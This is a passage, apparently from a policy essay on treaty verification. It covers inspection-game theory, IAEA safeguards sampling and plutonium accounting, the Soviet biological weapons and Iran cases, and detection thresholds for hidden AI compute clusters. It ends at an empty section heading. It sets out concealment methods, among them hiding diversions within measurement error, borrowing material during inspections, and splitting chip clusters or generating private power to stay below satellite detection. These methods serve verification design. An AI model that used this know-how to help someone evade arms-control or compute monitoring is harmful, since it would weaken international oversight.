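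The gain from announcing can be large. Suppose that, in the two-period game, a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as a missed one. Without an announcement, the inspector still inspects in the first period with probability one third, but the other side now violates in that period with probability two thirds. Von Stengel's formulas give the inspector an average score of −2/3. If the inspector publicly commits to the same probability of one third, the other side gains nothing by violating in the first period and complies. The inspector's average score rises to −1/3, and the other side's stays the same. The other side is indifferent between violating and complying at exactly this probability, but the inspector can make complying the better choice by raising it very slightly.

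The announcement deters cheating only if the inspector is committed to it. An inspector who expects compliance is tempted to save the inspection for later, and if the other side knows this, it won't be deterred. Maschler's inspector therefore uses something like a roulette wheel, whose odds the other side can check, to decide each time whether to inspect.

The other limitation is that the inspected side complies only while inspections remain, and violates as often as it can once they run out. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency of inspection and use a public randomising device, so that the inspector would have no fixed number of inspections to use up. In the example with a threshold of 25 per cent, the inspector would deter cheating in every period by keeping the chance of inspection slightly above that level.

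Later researchers made these models more realistic. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party may be trying to fool the inspector, and applies this to checking nuclear material and declared data. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, found that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing the inspection procedure can lead to compliance even when inspections sometimes produce false alarms. Avenhaus and Morton Canty extended the models to include the value of catching a violation early. Their survey with three colleagues, *Inspection games in arms control* (1996), describes how the INF Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the failures to stop secret nuclear work in Iraq and North Korea led researchers to pay more attention to the political side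 of verification.

Krass thought game theory could describe some decisions in an interesting way, but that its simplifications made it "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems. He seems right about the numbers, since nobody can say what a secret missile programme is worth to a government on a scale from −1 to 1. But the advice to keep some inspections in reserve and publish the odds holds for a wide range of payoffs, and it also applies to AI. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, a verifier re-runs a sample of a data centre's logged work. If a cheater had to falsify 100 log entries and the verifier re-ran a random 1 per cent of all entries, the chance of checking at least one false entry would be about 63 per cent.

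### Penalties that never come

The formula assumes that detection leads to a penalty. In *After Detection* (1961), Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, argued that governments could not count on this and that detection alone deters nobody. A state considering a violation asks what the other side will do about it, and Iklé thought the other side would often do very little. The violator can dispute the facts, and world opinion is vague and quickly moves on. A democratic government that has staked its reputation on a treaty may also be reluctant to admit that the treaty has failed, particularly if the remedy is an expensive arms programme.

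German rearmament is a precedent for a violation that was detected but not punished. In March 1935 Hitler made detection certain by announcing that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription, both in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany to build a navy 35 per cent the size of Britain's.

The formula can account for this. If a caught state is punished only some of the time and otherwise keeps its gains, the threshold applies to the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of punishment. In the example, a state that expects to be punished half the times it is caught must face a 50 per cent chance of detection rather than 25. If it expects punishment less than a quarter of the time, even perfect monitoring will not deter it. A government trying to deter such a state would do better to spend its money on preparing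 a response than on more sensors.

Rusk's third requirement was a partial reply to Iklé. A country that is ready to resume testing can respond to a violation with its own tests, and does not need a court or a coalition to punish the violator. In 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for a ban on atmospheric tests conditional on four safeguards, including readiness to resume such tests. But ending the treaty only takes away the benefits of the agreement. In the table above, that corresponds to P = 0 and a threshold of 50 per cent, and the threshold is higher still if the violator keeps a head start. Iklé's argument leaves open the possibility that a modest chance of detection can deter, but it makes figures as low as 25 or 30 per cent hard to defend unless the victim can do more than end the treaty.

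### Leaders who misjudge the odds

A leader acts on his own estimate of the detection probability, which may be far from the true one. If the real chance is 40 per cent and he thinks it is 10, he may cheat when the true figure would have deterred him. The Krasnoyarsk radar suggests another kind of error, since Moscow seems to have thought it could explain the building away.

Sykes and Evernden thought that uncertainty would make a violator more cautious. To hide a nuclear test in the waves from a large earthquake, a state would have to keep a weapon ready until a suitable earthquake came, detonate it within 100 seconds of the first waves arriving, and accurately predict the strength of its own signal. It would also have to build the test site and a private network of seismographs in complete secrecy, and it would not know how sensitive the other side's instruments were. These difficulties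 would deter a cautious government but might not deter an overconfident one, which most needs deterring.

This is why American officials disagreed about whether to keep their monitoring capabilities secret. Krass accepts that some doubt about what the other side can see helps deter cheating. Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator of SALT II, suspected that the Soviet Union underestimated US monitoring and would worry more if it knew more. Maschler's method offers a way around the disagreement where there are inspections, because the inspector can publish the odds and keep the dates secret. It helps less with satellites and spies, which may become useless once the other side understands how they work. A simpler precaution is to aim well above the threshold. If leaders are likely to think detection is only half as probable as it really is, a threshold of 25 per cent requires a real detection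 probability of 50 per cent.

### Small violations and very large gains

Many small violations are riskier than one large one only if each carries a separate chance of detection. If every violation is too small for the instruments to register, repetition doesn't make detection more likely, and a method of concealment that has worked once will often work again. According to the National Academies, critics of a complete nuclear test ban argued that Soviet scientists could keep testing below the seismic threshold and gradually gain on the United States, whose untested stockpile would deteriorate.

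Supporters of the ban replied that such tests would be too small to matter. According to a 1973 Senate statement in the Congressional Record, strategic weapons had yields ten times greater than the few kilotons at which cheating might go unnoticed. This argument depends on the size of the violation, so a higher probability of detecting large tests would not strengthen it. One objection is that very small tests could help maintain old weapons even if they could not produce new ones.

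Von Stengel's model includes repeated violations, such as thefts of nuclear material that are worth most to the thief when he has enough for a bomb. The inspector will not know how many thefts have already succeeded, but von Stengel found that the inspector's best strategy is the same whatever the number. This holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. Governments often ignore small violations, and when they do, a state can expect to get away with each one even if monitors see it.

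Deterring cheating requires a very high probability of detection when the gains are very large. If T rises from 20 to 100 in the original example while C and P stay the same, the threshold rises from 25 to 75 per cent. At T = 1,000 it is 97 per cent. The usual reply is that large gains normally take time to achieve, so monitors have several chances to find the project before it succeeds, and a victim who finds it early can prevent the gain as well as punish the attempt. This is much less reassuring if the last steps are quick or the winner becomes too strong to punish, which some people expect of advanced AI.

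### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is the hardest case for anyone who trusts in deterrence. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Before the treaty took effect in 1975, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that became the centre of the weapons programme. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

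In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980, but the Soviet biological weapons programme carried on. Western governments understood its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

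The Soviet Union could have withdrawn from the convention with only three months' notice, but it cheated instead. This is consistent with Sykes and Evernden's view that a state might cheat if the probability of detection was very low. The convention provided for no inspections, and a country that suspected a violation could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The formula predicts cheating when, as here, both the chance of detection and the likely penalty are small. The case therefore doesn't show whether inspections with a 30 per cent chance of success would have deterred Moscow.

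It does count against Brown's assumption that a large programme is hard to hide. The assumption was reasonable for missiles, which need silos and flight tests, but laboratories and fermenters look much the same from above whether they are making vaccines or weapons. The aftermath of Sverdlovsk also supports Iklé. The United States had good reason for suspicion ten years before Pasechnik defected, but it could not prove its case and imposed no penalty heavy enough to end the programme.

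Soviet beliefs about the United States mattered too. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the renunciation. A state that thinks its rival is cheating sees little benefit in complying. If that benefit, C, falls from 10 to 0 in the original example, the detection probability needed to deter cheating doubles from 25 to 50 per cent. Inspections of American laboratories might therefore have made Soviet cheating easier to deter, even if they made it no more likely to be detected.

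## How the International Atomic Energy Agency puts numbers on detection

American officials promised high confidence of catching Soviet violations but did not give a percentage. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to be more precise because its inspectors must decide how many containers to open and how often to return. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept these inspections, known as safeguards, to show that they are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to bombs. IAEA safeguards are the only verification system with published numerical targets for the size of violation to detect, how quickly to detect it, the probability of detection and the false-alarm rate.

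### The targets

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. The figure is higher for less enriched uranium, which needs further processing before it can be used in a weapon.

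The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. As a worst case, it assumes that the state has already built the necessary workshops, tested its methods and made all the non-nuclear parts. These conversion times are the basis for the timeliness goals listed in the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
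|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in most other forms | One month |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Some of the goals give inspectors more time than a state would need for conversion. A state that diverted plutonium metal could have finished bomb parts after ten days, but inspectors would still meet their goal if they found the loss after 30. The conversion time excludes transport and the final assembly of the bomb, so a complete weapon would take longer than ten days, but possibly still less than 30.

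The agency commonly sets the detection probability at 90 per cent (high), 50 per cent (medium) or 20 per cent (low). The 2001 edition put the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1 per cent as an example. In both editions, the reason for a low rate is that inspectors have to investigate every discrepancy the statistical tests flag.

Outsiders now find it harder to tell how often the agency meets these targets. In its annual safeguards report for 2000, the agency measured its performance against the quantity and timeliness goals. According to the FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, later reports gave progressively less such technical information and more about finances.

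### How many containers to check

Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. To obtain a significant quantity, a state has to empty at least four of them. If inspectors check n containers at random out of N, each emptied container has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the check, and the chance that all d emptied containers escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b, the accepted chance of a miss, and solving for n gives the agency's sampling formula:

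n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

With N = 100 and d = 4, and rounding up, the formula gives these sample sizes.

| Detection probability | Accepted chance of a miss (b) | Containers to check |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 44 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 16 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 6 |

Raising the detection probability from 50 to 90 per cent nearly triples the number of containers inspectors must check. The formula fixes the share of containers to check, so the number grows in proportion to the size of the store. With 1,000 containers of the same size, inspectors would have to check 438 to reach 90 per cent.

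A careful cheat might take 200 grams from each of 40 containers rather than empty four. In that case d is 40, and a sample of only six gives a 90 per cent chance of including at least one that is short. But the inspectors then have to notice that a tenth of a container's plutonium is missing, which takes a much better instrument than noticing that a container is empty. The agency therefore divides its sample among several methods, using quick ones to look for large losses and as few slow, precise measurements as it can.

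The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every bad container they pick. If their instrument missed one emptied container in five, checking 44 would give a detection probability of about 82 per cent instead of 90. The formula does not account for a state borrowing plutonium from another site to fill the gap during the inspection, which the agency lists as a concealment method. Inspectors can counter this by visiting both sites at the same time.

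The low level of 20 per cent looks weak. Independent monthly visits would raise the chance of detection to 93 per cent over a year, but the chance of detection within the one-month goal would still be 20 per cent. By the break-even formula, a 20 per cent chance would deter a state only if its loss from being caught were at least four times its gain from escaping detection. The agency counts deterrence among its aims but regards the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable", so it does not base its percentages on a calculation of this kind.

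### Measurement error at large plants

Counting containers is of little use at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. Much of the plutonium is in solution, moving through tanks and pipes. Inspectors have to measure it and draw up a balance, much as an accountant would:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

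The result is rarely zero, even when no material has been diverted, because every measurement has some error. A state can exploit this without falsifying any records. It can remove plutonium, accurately report the stock that remains, and hope that the unaccounted-for material looks like ordinary measurement error.

If the error in the whole balance is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, inspectors who raise an alarm whenever the shortfall exceeds 1.645σ will raise a false alarm at an honest plant 5 per cent of the time. For the alarm to go off with 95 per cent probability, the true loss must be another 1.645σ above that limit. The smallest loss that inspectors can detect this reliably is therefore 3.29σ.

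At a large plant, even a small percentage error amounts to a lot of plutonium. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would yield roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium. If the error in the annual balance were 1 per cent, a conventional assumption for such plants, σ would be 80 kg.

| False-alarm rate | Detection probability | Loss required | In significant quantities |
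|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 132 kg | 16 |
| 5% | 90% | 234 kg | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 263 kg | 33 |
| 1% | 95% | 318 kg | 40 |

If the state took one significant quantity over the year, the annual balance would raise an alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if nothing were missing. The test is therefore almost useless for detecting a theft of that size. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent spares honest operators some trouble but lets the state take another 55 kg before detection becomes 95 per cent likely.

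Drawing up the balance more often helps against a sudden theft. A month's throughput would be about 670 kg, and a 1 per cent error in it would be less than 7 kg, so inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kg (ignoring errors in measuring the stock). More frequent balances help much less against a slow theft. Random errors tend to cancel out over many measurements, but a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every time, and that error could hide the loss if a thief took a little plutonium each month.

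Japan has had an accounting gap of this size. In 2003 it announced that its older and smaller plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected over some 25 years of operation, about 3 per cent of the total. The government later revised the gap to 59 kg, after attributing much of the original figure to plutonium in waste and to overestimates of how much the spent fuel had contained. These explanations are plausible, but even the revised gap was more than seven significant quantities.

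At such plants, the agency supplements accounting with cameras and seals, and it checks that the pipes run where the operator's drawings show them. These measures make it harder to remove plutonium unnoticed, but their effect is much more difficult to express as a detection probability. The published targets therefore describe the system least well at the plants with the most plutonium.

### Whether the significant quantities are too large

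The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the US government has since declassified the statement that 4 kg is enough for a bomb. In the mid-1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA's figures were out of date and proposed cutting them to about an eighth. They thought a state could divert enough material for a bomb while the agency was looking for a much larger diversion.

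The agency answers that a significant quantity includes both the material inside a bomb and the material a state would unavoidably lose while converting and machining it. This is a reasonable defence of 8 kg if the state copies the 1945 design and loses a quarter of its plutonium, but a poor one if its design needs less.

A better reply to the critics is that the significant quantity is a planning target, and inspectors may well catch smaller thefts. In the store with 100 containers, checking 44 gives a 90 per cent chance of catching a theft of 8 kg and a 69 per cent chance of catching one of 4 kg. Halving the significant quantity would require inspectors to check 69 containers for the same 90 per cent chance, and cutting it to 1 kg would require 90. At a large reprocessing plant, a lower figure would achieve nothing by itself, because measurement error would still hide the same number of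 kilograms. The critics seem to be right about the physics, but a lower figure improves detection only if governments also pay for more inspections and better instruments. Negotiators who choose a threshold for AI chips will also have to weigh a lower threshold against the cost of verifying it.

### Sites that nobody declared

All these percentages concern material a state has declared. If the state builds a secret plant and feeds it with undeclared uranium, inspectors can check every declared container and find nothing wrong.

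Iraq did this in the 1980s. It was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors visited its declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared material in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with far wider powers uncovered an extensive secret programme, including a plant at Tarmiya that used large magnets to enrich uranium. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover. Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that safeguards had largely missed the programme.

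Iraq had also planned to divert nuclear material it had declared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a rushed effort to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel and make a single bomb within months, before inspectors could find the fuel missing. The Gulf War interrupted the work. The agency was monitoring this material, but its visits were six months apart, which left time for a quick diversion.

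The agency responded in 1993 with a reform programme intended to check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme led to the Additional Protocol in 1997, under which consenting states give the agency more information and access to more places. Inspectors can now wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send them to laboratories that analyse individual particles of uranium or plutonium a few thousandths of a millimetre across. A state that clears out a room before an inspection will find it hard to remove every particle.

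If a state has accepted the protocol and the agency finds no sign of diversion or secret activity, the agency can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. After drawing this conclusion, the agency may inspect declared material less often and allow itself longer to detect a loss, reasoning that diverted material is less dangerous in a country with no hidden plant to process it.

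There is no published detection probability for a hidden plant, and the agency probably could not calculate one, because the sampling formula needs N, the number of items, and nobody knows how many secret buildings a state has. This matters because a state that wants a bomb can choose its route. If it faces a 90 per cent chance of detection when it diverts declared plutonium and a 30 per cent chance when it builds a secret enrichment plant, it will build the plant, and raising the chance of detecting diversion to 99 per cent will not deter it. Since the early 2000s the agency has moved towards planning inspections for each state as a whole, and now analyses the routes by which that state could obtain material for a bomb.

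Allison and Herzog think that safeguards and national intelligence together kept the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the post-Cold War period. They add that detection has improved in bursts, usually after a crisis exposed a weakness, as happened with Iraq and with the discovery of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran is the clearest current example of a missed timeliness goal. On 12 June 2025 it told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

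The IAEA's June report to its board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on the day the attacks began. The agency had verified all but 8 kg of this. At 60 per cent enrichment, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

Because this is highly enriched uranium, the timeliness goal is one month. At the end of July 2025, the agency reminded Iran that verification was overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2026). Iran had already passed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on procedures for resuming inspections in September 2025, but Iran declared that agreement void in November. Inspectors returned to nearly all the facilities that had not been bombed,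 but to none of the bombed ones. New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again, and by early June the agency had returned only to the Bushehr power plant.

According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), which covers the agency's latest report, from 13 November 2026, inspectors have still not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. The agency also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Seventeen months have passed since the bombing, and the agency's goal is one month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting six days after the agency's report.

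Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The IAEA maintains that a state may not suspend its safeguards obligations for any reason. Iran has an obvious motive for secrecy even if it has diverted nothing, since an attacker could use an accurate report of the uranium's location to target it.

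The missed goal therefore does not show that Iran is making a bomb. The one-month figure assumes that a state has working facilities to convert the uranium, and the bombing may have destroyed Iran's. But the missed goal is not reassuring either. Satellite images have shown vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium, and the agency cannot tell from them what the vehicles were doing. The EU told the agency's board that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

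Even full access would not immediately restore what the agency knew on 12 June 2025. Inspectors would have to draw up a new balance for a stock that Iran may have moved and that bombs may have buried or scattered. If 30 kg were missing, they would have to determine whether it was under the rubble or in a workshop they did not know about.

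## How large an AI violation would have to be to matter

American officials could measure a militarily significant violation in missiles or warheads, and the IAEA compares a diversion with the amount of material needed for one bomb. AI has no such unit, because a state gains power from what a trained model can do, whereas monitors can only count chips, estimate computation or look for buildings.

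### Chips, computation, capability or months

Counting chips is the nearest AI counterpart to counting missiles. Different types of chip can be compared in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. A limit on chips would apply to a secret stockpile before anyone used it. But the same 10,000 chips could run a chatbot or train a forbidden model, and small numbers of chips can also do harm. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates the computing power needed for a range of AI-powered attacks and finds that ten V100s, an old type of Nvidia chip, would be enough for any of them. Ten V100s would cost a few thousand dollars on eBay. Such attacks could hurt many people without shifting the balance between states, so an agreement about military power might leave them out, but one about public safety would have to cover them.

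Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to make a model. It is a better guide to capability than a count of chips because it accounts for time. For example, 16 chips running for two years do as much work as 1,000 chips running for 12 days. However, a limit on training does not restrict the use of a finished model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A state that had promised to delete a dangerous model but secretly kept a copy could use it without breaking the training limit.

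A limit on capability would most directly address what states fear, such as a model that can do AI research by itself. But nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Tests would reveal a violation only after training, and only if inspectors knew the model existed.

Negotiators could also measure a violation by how many months a compliant state would need to catch up with the covert project. This fits the idea of a balance of power, since a two-month lead is much less worrying than a three-year one. But monitors cannot observe a lead directly. They would have to infer it from their estimate of the computation the project had used and from the speed of progress elsewhere, which the agreement itself might have slowed.

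### What size of facility monitors could find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a hidden facility must be to escape detection. It concludes that as facilities shrink, searching for hidden chips fails sooner than tracking new chips or supervising declared ones. The main clue to a hidden facility is its cooling, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat.

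| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside | Could monitors find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Yes, and it is difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | Mostly, unless the state hides it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Much less likely |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Not by its appearance or power use |

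A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out. A program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four that were smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

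These estimates are for facilities that nobody is trying to hide. A state could generate its own electricity to keep a site out of the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if it is actively concealed. A state could also divide the chips among several sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, so 20 such sites could hold 100,000 chips while each stayed below the size that satellites reliably detect.

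Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate the largest cluster that could be hidden today. They start with 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of these to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese buyers and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

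The last step is a guess, and the others rely on rough data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The 20.2 million are H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated the "Other" category by about a million, as much as the whole unexplained remainder. Some chips also disappear from the records through smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

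A more serious problem is that knowing who owns chips does not reveal where they are. Five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but Epoch AI has located only about 15 per cent of it. If the United States secretly used one of those companies' chips, knowing which company owned them would help China little. A million is therefore at best a rough ceiling on what someone could hide outside the known companies. It is also out of date, because the chip designer Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

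Even a million H100-equivalents would be a very large violation, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025.

### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that believes superintelligent AI would probably lead to human extinction if developers built it with present methods. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a full draft treaty with these limits:

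- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is forbidden.
- Further training of an existing model is forbidden above 10²³ FLOP.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared and monitored facility.

The main limit is lower than the amount of computation used to train some models that already existed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for example. The draft separately limits further training of existing models because the public can already download many powerful ones, and no treaty could recall them.

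Scher and colleagues set the limits so low partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low. A low limit also leaves some margin in case training methods become more efficient. The 16-chip limit follows from the training limits, since 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Few private individuals own that many, because 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues considered a lower limit, perhaps eight chips, but expect even 16 to be hard to enforce. They think monitors could easily find 100,000 chips and probably 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

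Other proposals set very different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, four of which give a number for the largest permitted training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid training above 10²⁵ FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues and the physicist Anthony Aguirre both put the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's. By comparison, critics of the IAEA's 8 kg threshold wanted to lower it by a factor of eight.

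The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each limit. It uses the MIRI draft's assumption that H100s run at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| H100s in the hidden cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
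| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

A shipping container with 100 chips could break the MIRI limit in four months. Breaking a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would take about 100,000 chips, which are much harder to hide. The detection probability therefore depends heavily on the limit. Negotiators could make almost any agreement look well verified by raising the limit, much as the State Department made New START look well verified by using a lenient test.

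Scher and colleagues do not expect satellites to find a container. Their draft gives each state 120 days to register its clusters and move them into declared facilities, using sales records, compulsory reporting and police powers, while foreign inspectors watch. This could work well against a company that hides chips from its own government, but it is much weaker if the government itself is cheating. The draft acknowledges that a state might deliberately undermine its own search, and would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to catch this.

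### Proposals that cover only large projects

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Running 3,000 H100s for three months would amount to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 20 times the MIRI limit. They add that it may be practical to cover only projects with hundreds of thousands of chips.

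Baker and colleagues leave out smaller projects partly to protect privacy, since a lower threshold would eventually bring inspectors to ordinary people's computers. Another reason is that many of the proposed checks involve sampling and approximate measurements, so a small violation could look like random error, as a small theft does at a plutonium plant. They admit that running an advanced model on a small scale might also be dangerous.

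Their threshold is meant to rise as leading developers use more and better chips. That makes sense if states mainly fear falling behind, because a project far smaller than the leading ones is unlikely to overtake them. It makes much less sense if they mainly fear a fixed capability, such as designing a biological weapon, because the computation needed for that capability falls every year. The MIRI draft suits that fear better, but its limit would also have to keep falling.

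### Why the threshold moves

Developers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so each year they need less computation to reach a given capability. The size of this reduction is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an improvement of roughly two to six times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests an even higher rate. All these estimates are based on little data, because developers often keep their training computation secret and few tests of ability stay useful for long.

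Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100-equivalents and four months of training today. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the number of chips needed for the same capability in the same time after t years is

100,000 / gᵗ

| Efficiency gain per year | Falls to 10,000 chips after | Falls to 1,000 after | Falls to 100 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
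| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 50 times | 7 months | 14 months | 21 months |

By Epoch AI's best guess, a project that would need one of the world's larger data centres today would fit into a container in three years. Monitors who had a good chance of finding it at first would have very little chance by the second year, even if their satellites and informants were just as good. Newer chips also use less electricity for the same work, so the facility would be even harder to notice.

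The same rates convert extra computation into a lead in months. If a covert project trains with ten times the computation others are allowed to use, its lead equals one year of efficiency gains at Epoch AI's best guess. If efficiency doubles each year, the lead is more than three years, and if it grows 50-fold each year, the lead is seven months.

Some evidence supports the slower rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the biggest improvements of the past decade helped large training runs far more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain could be as little as 20 times, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field as a whole. But 16 H100s can perform 10¹⁶ operations in under a second, and any serious covert project would be far above that scale, so the low figure offers limited reassurance about hidden clusters. Epoch AI calculates that the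 same research implies a gain of about 2.2 times a year at 10²³ FLOP, although this estimate extrapolates from much smaller experiments and leaves out gains from better data.

The moving threshold is a problem for the MIRI draft too. If efficiency improves tenfold in a year, 16 unmonitored chips could achieve in 73 days what used to take them two years. The draft is a year old, so at that rate a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would now produce roughly what took 10²⁵ FLOP when the draft appeared, and DeepSeek-V3 needed less than 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. They would also ban research that makes training more efficient. A ban might slow efficiency gains, but these can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that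 one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

A model can also become more capable without new training. Reasoning models do better when they run longer on a problem, so a model that stayed within the training limit might reach a dangerous capability once its owner gave it enough computing power. Barnett notes that if this took a lot of computing power, it might be possible only in large clusters that inspectors were already monitoring. If it took little, inspectors would have to monitor how people use existing models, and so watch far more chips and far more lawful activity.

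### Which hidden capability would change the balance

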